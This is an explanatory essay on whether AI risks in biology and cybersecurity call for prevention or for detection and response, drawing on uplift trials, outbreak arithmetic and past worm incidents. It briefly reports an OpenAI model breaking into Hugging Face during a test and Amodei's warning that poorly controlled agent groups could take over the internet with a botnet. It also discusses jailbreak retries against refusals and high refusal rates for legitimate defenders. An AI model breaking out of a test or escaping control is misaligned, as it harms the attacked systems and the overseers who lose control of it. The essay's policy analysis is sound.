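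Wildavsky also stressed that the same thing often both causes and prevents harm. A vaccine may injure a few people and protect many more, so banning it because of the injuries can make the population less safe. Because people predict dangers badly, money spent guarding against particular dangers is often wasted, while wealth, skilled engineers and good hospitals help against dangers that nobody foresaw. He accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger reliably and know how to prevent it.

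The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change how they work slowly, especially where safety matters. If they are right, people will have time to notice failures and correct them. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by working on the model alone. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so much of the defence has to come from email filters and other protections outside the model.

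Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They think such limits would be hard to enforce, and that society would come to depend on a few safeguards and have little practice at coping if those failed. They would rather strengthen software security and public health, collect better evidence about incidents, and choose policies that help whether or not the worst forecasts come true.

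Prevention can cause irreversible losses too. If blocking an AI system delays a cancer drug by two years, the drug will come too late for patients who die in the meantime. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) therefore recommends comparing the worst case of releasing a technology with the worst case of withholding it, including the lost benefits. It favours blocking a release only when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent.

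Rules may also outlast the reasons for them. A company that has paid to comply may defend a rule because it keeps out competitors, while people who would have benefited from a product nobody built have no reason to complain. Even the prospect of liability can discourage invention. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after the possibility arose that product liability law would be extended.

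In the two-period example, if a temporary delay might become permanent, waiting is worth 9 multiplied by the chance that the delay ends. If the irreversible loss is 150, waiting is better than release unless the chance of a permanent delay is more than two-thirds. If the loss is 100, release is worth 8 and becomes the better choice when that chance is above about 11%. The objection is therefore strong when the possible harm is moderate and weaker when it is very large.

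Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is most convincing for harms that require wide use, such as job losses. An attacker does not have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganise. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026, so slow adoption by customers gave no protection. Resilience also depends on responding effectively within the response window, and on smaller failures happening early enough for people to learn from them.

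### Precaution within limits

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a rule against anything that might cause serious harm gives no guidance, because forbidding something can also cause serious harm. He defends two narrower principles instead.

For irreversible harms, Sunstein thinks society should be willing to pay to keep its options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares later. How much depends on how serious the loss would be and how much people are likely to learn. For catastrophic harms, he would give special attention to bad outcomes even if they are improbable, partly because a large disaster can cause further losses, such as panic or economic collapse, that the original estimate left out. If nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks it may be reasonable to eliminate the worst possible outcome, as long as doing so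 is not too costly and does not create a comparable danger.

This gives a way to compare the harm with the lost benefits Wildavsky describes, though it doesn't refute his point. If a drug is found two years late, the patients who die in the meantime can't be brought back, but later patients still receive it, whereas human extinction would leave no later patients. The comparison supports strong precautions against the largest harms but gives little reason to delay a product whose failures people can correct.

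Governments still have to decide before they have all the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the **evidence dilemma**. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks and about which safeguards work arrives slowly. A government that acts early may impose ineffective or unnecessary rules, but one that waits for strong evidence may be unprepared when the harm comes.

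The dilemma is worst when only the harm itself can provide the evidence. If a contained test can provide it, a government can require safeguards based on the test results instead of waiting for harm, and developers of less capable models avoid paying for safeguards they do not need.

### Disagreements about facts and values

People who share values can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about a probability. In the irreversible case, release and waiting are equally good if the chance of harm is 6.25%, assuming waiting reveals whether the harm would occur. Someone who puts the chance at 5% should favour release, while someone who puts it at 10% should favour waiting. People may also disagree about how often tests miss dangerous abilities, how quickly AI will spread, or how often governments repeal rules they no longer need. These are factual questions, so better evidence could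 narrow the disagreement, though it may not settle the probability of a harm without precedent.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose the irreversible loss were 50 instead of 150. Releasing the product would then be worth 13 on average and waiting 9, so someone who cares only about the average would release it, while someone who gives priority to avoiding the worst outcome would wait. People also differ over how much the interests of future generations should count, and whether it is fair to expose everyone to a risk so that some can benefit.

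The question of who should bear the burden of proof involves both kinds of disagreement. Wildavsky's approach puts the burden largely on those who want to forbid a technology, while a strict precautionary rule puts it on the developer. Which is better depends partly on whether a missed danger or a lost benefit is the worse mistake, which is a judgement about values. It also depends on who can produce the evidence more easily. Before release that is usually the developer, which has the model and can test it, but also has a commercial interest in the result.

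## Could a pandemic started with AI help be contained after it begins?

Suppose 100 people in a large city catch an engineered virus, and the total number of infections doubles every three days. After 30 days, the total has doubled ten times, to about 100,000 (100 × 2^10 = 102,400). A health department can trace the contacts of a few hundred patients, but not of 100,000. If officials treat 100,000 infections as the point where containment has failed, they have 30 days to respond.

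The window depends heavily on how fast the virus spreads:

| Days since the first 100 infections | Infections if they double every 3 days | Infections if they double every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 320 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 100,000 | 3,200 |
| 40 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The time available also depends on the size of the release. An outbreak that began with 1,600 infections would be four doublings ahead of one that began with 100, which would leave 18 days instead of 30.

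Constant doubling is a fair model only while almost everyone can still catch the disease and people behave as usual. In a city of 10 million, 100,000 infections is 1% of the population, so almost everyone can still catch it. By day 40 about a tenth of the city has caught it, and growth slows noticeably. By day 79 the formula would give more infections than there are people on Earth. Real outbreaks usually slow well before most people have been infected, because frightened people stay at home and governments close schools and workplaces. The model is also poor for the first few infections, when an outbreak may die out by chance.

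### How quickly people notice and respond

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have symptoms that routine tests can't explain. The earliest known COVID-19 patients in Wuhan fell ill in the first part of December 2019, and the city's health authorities announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December. The outbreak therefore went unrecognized for about three weeks after the first known symptoms, and longer after the first infection. At the growth rate in the example, infections would double seven times in three weeks, so about 12,800 people would have caught the virus and officials would have nine days left.

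Sewage can give an earlier sign of an outbreak, because people shed traces of a virus whether or not they see a doctor. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular germs. *Revealing the hidden burden* explains that this lets researchers find viruses nobody knew to look for. But it also turns up many unfamiliar viruses that may not cause disease, so someone still has to work out which ones do.

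Wastewater sequencing coverage is thin so far. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* presents the largest public dataset of this kind. Its 27 sites, in nine states, serve 13 million people, or about 4% of the US population. The results followed known trends in COVID-19 and flu, which is encouraging, but they don't show how many days of warning the network would give of a new virus. The dataset has 1,206 samples from two years, or about one per site every 16 days if every site took part throughout. On that schedule, the next sample would come eight days after an outbreak began, on average. By then the outbreak would have grown more than sixfold, and the laboratory would still have to analyse the sample.

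In *What is the functional reach of wastewater surveillance for respiratory viruses*, University of Louisville researchers found respiratory viruses harder to detect in sewage than gut bacteria. People shed less of these viruses in faeces and urine. This is a serious limitation, since flu and COVID-19 both spread mainly through the air.

Once officials know about an outbreak, they can act without a vaccine. In 2003 health workers ended the SARS epidemic after about 8,000 known cases by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. This worked largely because people with SARS were most infectious after they became ill. People with COVID-19 often infected others before they had symptoms, and the same methods failed to stop the disease in most countries.

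Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, almost 11 months later. By then the official death toll was about 1.5 million. Governments and health organisations have since adopted the goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines approved and ready for larger-scale production within 100 days of identifying a threat (International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*). CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, traces the goal to Britain's G7 presidency in 2021 in its *100 Days Mission*.

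Meeting that target would save many lives, but it would not by itself contain a fast outbreak. A COVID-19 vaccine ready 100 days after the genome was published would have arrived around 20 April 2020, when the virus had already reached nearly every country. If officials in the example recognised the outbreak on day 21 and immediately slowed its doubling time from three days to ten, about 13 million people would have caught the virus after another 100 days. To keep the total near 130,000, officials would have to stretch the doubling time to 30 days, and factories would still need time to produce enough doses. A vaccine can therefore complete containment only if other measures have already almost stopped the spread.

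The target may be out of reach for now. Health Policy Watch reports that the secretariat, in its January 2026 assessment, considered it impossible to meet in many areas because of falling investment and reliance on a few funders.

Containment is therefore plausible for a virus that spreads slowly or makes people visibly ill before they infect others. For a virus that spreads quickly and before people look ill, a response can reduce deaths but is not a reliable way to stop a pandemic.

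### Attacks that do not spread

In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines during the morning rush hour, killing 13 people and injuring thousands (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The victims could not start a chain of further poisonings, so the toll depended on how much gas the attackers released and how many people it reached.

Some biological agents are limited in the same way. Anthrax very rarely passes from one person to another, and the accidental release at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed dozens of people without starting an epidemic. A large release of a non-contagious agent could kill far more, but it would harm only people exposed to the released material, so the number of new victims falls towards zero once people have left the area or cleaned it up.

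This difference puts chemical weapons and non-contagious agents closer to the harms that people can handle by detecting and responding. Emergency services can treat the victims, and police can look for the attackers before they strike again. A hundred such attacks would be terrible, but each would need its own materials and people and would give investigators another chance to intervene. A contagious virus can keep spreading after the first release without any further action by the attacker.

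Deaths are irreversible, so developers still need to test their models and add safeguards before release, then monitor the models afterwards. The safeguards can be less strict than those for contagious pathogens, because a failure would not put the whole world at risk.

### Does AI make an attack more likely?

An outbreak grows the same way whether or not AI helped to start it. The case for restricting AI therefore also depends on **uplift**, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with other sources, such as the internet.

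The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

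Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff told them the goals but gave no guidance on how to reach them, and supplied an inventory that included useless materials.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

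After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to be conclusive. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but the actual rates were much lower. At those rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

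The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

A later analysis gives a reason to expect more uplift from newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination that could have worked, although the trial had counted 56 as requesting the right materials. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate in the practical work might have been as high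 as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the trial's count. The lower figure had made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

The models had often given wrong advice about this choice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. But the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled, so better advice might not have produced more successes. Only another laboratory trial could show whether it would, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

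A newer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested novices on work done entirely on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Models working alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. The sharp contrast with the laboratory trial means that a high score on a written biology test is a poor guide to what a novice can make.

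### The sceptics' case

Many biologists think the need for practical skill protects the public more than secrecy does. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that written methods have been available for decades and that the hard part is carrying them out. Laboratory workers learn by failing repeatedly while someone experienced corrects them. Even measuring small amounts of liquid can take a student more than 50 attempts to get right. If lack of practical skill is the main obstacle, a chatbot that explains the instructions more clearly doesn't remove it.

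*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that this combines two kinds of skill. A beginner can learn basic techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Working out why an unfamiliar experiment has failed takes years of practice, but the paper argues that some routes to causing harm don't require that skill.

The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports each side. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult, so basic skills are evidently easier to learn than the sceptics suggest. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, so a long series of steps is still too hard for most beginners.

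The record of past biological attacks supports scepticism about the risk from AI. Successful attacks are "exceedingly rare", according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, partly because people who want to carry them out seldom have the expertise and resources. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, failed in its attempts to use biological weapons before it turned to sarin. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy thinks current chatbots have a relatively limited effect on the overall risk, according to a *New York Times* report cited by enikos.gr. He is more concerned about future models built specifically for biological research.

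A reassuring record is less useful when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Suppose ten groups each attempt an attack with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI made each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about 13%, or to about 23% at the upper end of the trial's interval. The starting figures are invented, and AI's uplift could be very different for a real attack than for a laboratory task. But the calculation shows that modest help can matter when the possible damage is very large. AI might also lead more groups to try.

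### What Anthropic concluded in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with producing known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with creating novel ones.

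In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same pair of conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July.

A model can give attackers significant help and still fall below the higher threshold, CB-2, probably because of how the threshold is worded. CB-2 used to describe help for teams with expert support and moderate resources. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic revised it to describe a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The company calls the change a clarification, but the new wording appears more demanding, because a model could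 speed up a team's work considerably without replacing its best scientist.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking the evidence behind the judgement. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's later finding that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either, and knew of no new automated test for that threshold since May 2026.

These thresholds separate known weapons from novel ones, but how containable an agent is depends mainly on whether it spreads between people. A novel poison can't cause a pandemic, but a known virus can if few people are immune to it, as the return of H1N1 flu in 1977 showed. Novelty still matters, because doctors may already have a test or vaccine for a known virus and would have to develop one for a new virus. But a company that reserved its strongest safeguards for novel weapons would not apply them to some of the agents that are hardest to contain.

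### Where prevention is needed

It is justified to prevent AI from giving anyone, even once, substantial help to make, modify or release a pathogen that spreads easily between people. The damage could be global, there may be less time to respond than detection and vaccines require, and a small first release could grow into a catastrophe.

This doesn't justify keeping AI out of biology. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the information used to create a biological weapon is also used to create a vaccine. Restricting that information for everyone would slow the work that shortens a pandemic. The leading companies check the identity and purpose of users who want the most advanced biological capabilities, and block suspicious requests from others. The developer of an open-weight model has to decide before publishing it whether those capabilities are safe for everyone to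 have.

Some preventive measures work whatever software an attacker uses. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers and refuse orders for dangerous sequences. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy, taking full effect in October 2027, that requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that do this. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomes the policy's inspections and penalties but notes that it doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that suppliers elsewhere may adopt American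 standards to keep access to the American market.

Screening synthetic DNA can't catch every attempt, so governments also need to prepare for an outbreak. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic came from nature or from an attack.

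Better preparation could eventually reduce the need for restrictions. If surveillance reliably found a new virus by day 10 of the example, officials would face about 1,000 infections instead of 12,800 and have 20 days left instead of nine. With isolation facilities ready and a vaccine that already worked against related viruses, they might contain most outbreaks. Governments would need to show in realistic exercises that they could act this quickly, including against viruses that spread without symptoms at first, before developers relaxed their safeguards.

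New evidence about uplift could also change the case for controls. If a larger laboratory trial with current models found little benefit for novices, the case for restricting ordinary biology questions would be weaker. That result would be weaker evidence about trained scientists, who can recognise bad advice and already have the practical skills. A large benefit for either group would strengthen the case for controls, especially on open-weight models and specialised models that design genetic sequences.

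## Which cyberattacks can be absorbed, and which cannot?

Detecting and responding is a reasonable strategy for most cyberattacks, because criminals usually break into one company at a time, and that company repairs the damage while everyone else carries on. It works much less well when one attack disables a system that many other organisations need, or reaches thousands of victims before anyone reacts. A worm can spread that fast because it copies itself from one machine to another without anyone opening a file. The number of machines it infects can double in seconds, whereas infections from an engineered virus might take three days to double.

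### Attacks that people already repair

Fraud, ransomware and espionage happen every day, so banks, companies and police have routines for them. A bank can often freeze or refund a fraudulent payment. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key, but a company with good backups can restore the files itself instead of paying. Insurance may cover part of the loss. Insurers can afford this because attacks on different companies are mostly independent, so premiums from many customers pay for the losses of a few.

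The harm from espionage is harder to repair, because the victim cannot take back information once a spy has it. But the loss rarely extends beyond what one organisation kept on its network.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which a group sponsored by the Chinese state used its Claude model. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, the group tried to infiltrate about 30 targets, and Anthropic claimed that AI did 80–90% of the work. Only a few attempts succeeded. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing it and banning accounts. Its announcement gave no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers had been active before Anthropic noticed them.

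Security specialists doubted parts of this account. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that experts thought Anthropic had played down the human contribution. Whether people or Claude did most of the work, the damage was small enough for other organisations to carry on as normal.

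AI could change this by increasing the number of attacks. A security firm that can clean up after 30 break-ins a month can't handle 3,000, so victims would wait longer and lose more even if no attack were worse than today's. Anthropic was able to stop this group only because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have been able to notice them.

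### Detecting, stopping and recovering are separate problems

Three fast-moving events went wrong at different stages. The first two were malicious programs, and the third was an accident at a security company.

| Event | Reach | Stopping the cause | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm, January 2003 | At least 75,000 machines, most of them within 10 minutes | Many networks blocked its traffic within an hour, which was too late to limit the spread | Quick, because restarting a machine removed the worm and a patch kept it out |
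| NotPetya, June 2017 | Companies in dozens of countries, with about $10 billion in damage | Companies disconnected their networks, often after the program had already crossed them | Days to months of rebuilding |
| Faulty CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | About 8.5 million machines | The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes | Days to weeks, much of it by hand |

The earlier example of a program that doubles every 8.5 seconds was based on a real worm, Slammer. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs its growth partly from traffic sent to a block of unused internet addresses. At its initial rate, the worm would grow from one infected machine to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. The spread slowed after about three minutes because copies of the worm competed for network capacity. Code Red, a worm from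 2001, took 37 minutes to double. At that rate the same growth would take about ten hours, which is long enough for people to respond.

Slammer was easy to detect because it clogged networks, and its traffic was unusually simple to block without disturbing other services. Blocking it relieved the congestion, but by then the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could work against a worm that fast. A fix for the flaw had been available for about six months, so the worm infected only machines whose owners hadn't installed it.

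The lasting damage was small because Slammer carried no destructive instructions. Even so, *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) reports that it disrupted some of Bank of America's cash machines and the terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle. The paper also describes how a worse worm could have gone quiet after infecting its targets and stayed on more than 75,000 machines, ready for later use. Investigators might then have needed hours or days just to identify the attack.

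NotPetya was a destructive program hidden in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. The American and British governments identified its makers as Russian military officers. The program spread through the internal networks of international companies and encrypted their disks. Victims had no working way to decrypt them, so stopping the program did not restore the machines it had already reached. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. This was partly luck, because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected the last intact copy of the directory that its network needed. An offline backup would have served the same purpose.

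NotPetya also showed a limit to insurance. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. The two sides settled in 2024 after years in court. When one attack hits many customers at once, an insurer can't rely on premiums from unaffected customers to cover the losses, so insurance is least dependable in the largest attacks.

The CrowdStrike accident was hard to recover from, even though the company knew what it had changed and faced no attacker. The update went out to customers almost simultaneously and crashed an average of nearly 110,000 machines for every minute it was available. Many of those machines then crashed each time they started, so they couldn't download a correction and technicians had to repair them in person. Microsoft estimated that the update affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers, but these included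 machines at hospitals, banks and airlines, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and waited for problems, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since adopted staged releases. Staging wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled the whole update system, because they could send a destructive program to everyone at once. Vendors therefore also need to protect that system in advance.

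Measures such as dividing networks into isolated segments and keeping offline backups reduce the damage from an event even if nobody predicted its cause, but they have to work under pressure. The Five Eyes countries told company leaders to make sure their controls would perform in a real incident, in a 2026 statement quoted by Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners*.

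Some damage would take a long time to repair even with good preparation. A utility can reload its software from a backup, but if an attack destroys large electrical transformers, manufacturers may need years to replace them. Attacks that would do this across a region need to be prevented before the first one occurs.

### What AI models could do by late 2026

Very few people have the skill to find an unknown flaw in well-protected software and turn it into a working attack. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could do much of this work. Fortune (2026) reports that the model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which Anthropic said had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic also claimed to have used the model to find thousands of other serious flaws.

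Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to vetted members of a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws in their own products first. The security executive Alex Stamos, quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), said that among Anthropic's models only Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a complete attack without human help.

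Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, as Astra did, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer the browser was running on.

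OpenAI's safeguards for Astra include training it to refuse harmful requests. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has filters outside the model. Still, the calculation suggests that refusals mainly delay a determined attacker, so OpenAI also has to detect the attempts and respond.

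OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Slammer worm infected most of its targets within 10 minutes. The monitoring would be too slow to contain such a worm once it was spreading, but it could still prevent the attack if it detected the preparations, which may take much longer than the attack itself.

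At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, so its release was restricted too. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical as well. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. It also helped them develop working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Most of these figures come from OpenAI, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified the 81 browser flaws as high severity.

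Criminals are using AI for similar work. On 11 May 2026 Google announced that it had detected a major cybercrime group that had used AI to find an unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) describes this as the first such case. This near miss was useful, but we cannot know how many similar plans went undetected.

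### Can defenders repair flaws before attackers use them?

Giving defenders a model first helps only if they finish the repairs. Someone has to check that a flaw is real, write a patch and persuade users to install it. Publishing the patch also shows attackers where the flaw is, which puts anyone who delays installing it at greater risk.

Attackers often move faster than the owners of vulnerable machines. Verma, Patel and Dulude found in *The Industrialization of Botnets* that operators of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) now exploit flaws within hours of disclosure and keep using old flaws that owners never patched. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* has broader but older figures for serious flaws that attackers were known to be using. Mass exploitation typically began within about five days, while organisations took about 55 days after patches became available to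 fix half of the flaws. Attackers therefore already had a lead of about 50 days before any of the 2026 models existed.

Supporters of early access think AI can speed up fixing flaws as well as finding them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes using the company's models to write patches for critical flaws in browsers and operating systems. Attacks on well-protected systems also tend to need several flaws in sequence, so fixing just one may block the attack.

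The security company Palo Alto Networks offers some evidence for this view. It scanned its own products with Mythos under Project Glasswing, and in May 2026 it published 26 security notices covering 75 flaws, up from its usual fewer than five notices a month. It said that nobody was exploiting the new flaws. The critical blog flyingpenguin, which quotes these figures, argues that the company's own list of notices contradicts its account. If the figures are right, defenders found a large batch of flaws before attackers did.

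Many practitioners think finding flaws was never the main difficulty. According to Insurance Journal, one researcher with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months or years. *Security Experts Pour Cold Water On Claude Mythos Hacking Apocalypse* identifies checking and patching as the bottleneck. It also quotes Isaac Evans, founder of the software security firm Semgrep, who called Mythos "a real technical advance" but considered the public alarm unsupported by what people knew.

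These practitioners meant to calm fears about Mythos, but their argument also gives reason for concern. If maintainers already know of more flaws than they can fix, a better search tool adds to the backlog, and an attacker with a similar tool can find and exploit those still unfixed.

Reports of GPT-6 Cyber's Linux work leave the state of that queue unclear. CNA reports that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to maintainers, with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a claim that maintainers had already patched everything OpenAI found. It also puts the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or under $1,300 for each of the 948 issues. At that price, large software companies can afford to examine their products thoroughly, and so could a well-funded criminal group if it had a comparable model.

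A patch protects nobody until users install it. Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers have anything similar, and spend two months finding flaws and writing patches. Users then have about 120 days to install them. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines are patched every 55 days, about 22% will still be exposed when attackers catch up. That may be tolerable for attacks that hit one company at a time, but patching at this rate isn't much protection against a worm. Slammer spread entirely among machines that had gone unpatched for six months.

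How much a head start helps therefore depends on the software. Browsers usually update themselves, so most users could be safe within days. A factory controller or an old home router may never receive a patch, and its owner would do better to disconnect it from the internet or replace it.

Access rules can also hold back the people they are meant to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Some researchers complain that this puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from open-weight models. OpenAI has responded with access tiers for approved security workers, and promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as infrastructure operators and volunteer maintainers of open-source software. The subsidy could matter more than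 making the model more capable, because small organisations have the fewest people to make repairs.

Restricting the most capable models seems justified while these repairs are under way, but this prevention lasts only until someone else develops a similar model. Defenders have to get patches installed before then.

### Amodei's warning about a botnet

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warned of an attack far too large to absorb. He was concerned about a group of AI agents as poorly controlled as the one behind that break-in, but more capable. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), such a group could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him as putting the possible damage at hundreds of billions of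 dollars, at least 20 times that of NotPetya.

Police and security companies commonly disrupt a botnet by seizing or blocking the servers that control it. This is becoming harder. Trend Micro describes a lone criminal who used AI to move the control system of a working botnet in six minutes. Seizing servers and cleaning infected machines, two of the usual ways to recover, would no longer work against a botnet that could move faster than investigators and reinfect machines after their owners cleaned them.

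Taking over the entire internet is still much harder than anything in the public record. Slammer could infect only machines running particular Microsoft database software. A larger botnet would need to exploit flaws in many different systems and keep finding new flaws as owners installed patches. GPT-6 Cyber's results suggest that finding flaws is less of an obstacle than it used to be, but nobody has publicly demonstrated the other steps of such a takeover. However, the CrowdStrike accident affected under 1% of Windows machines and still did enormous damage, so a botnet wouldn't have to control everything to do the same.

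Several critics questioned Amodei's motives. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and argues that slowing the most advanced work would protect the companies already ahead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports a similar suspicion that the industry wants rules it can control, and notes that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its competitors, which doesn't make the forecast false but is a reason to seek independent evidence for it.

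Others objected to the proposed remedy of AI companies slowing down. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie says that people who think they can control the speed of development are deluding themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* argues that more capable AI can also detect malicious activity, and that a halt could leave less responsible companies or countries in the lead.

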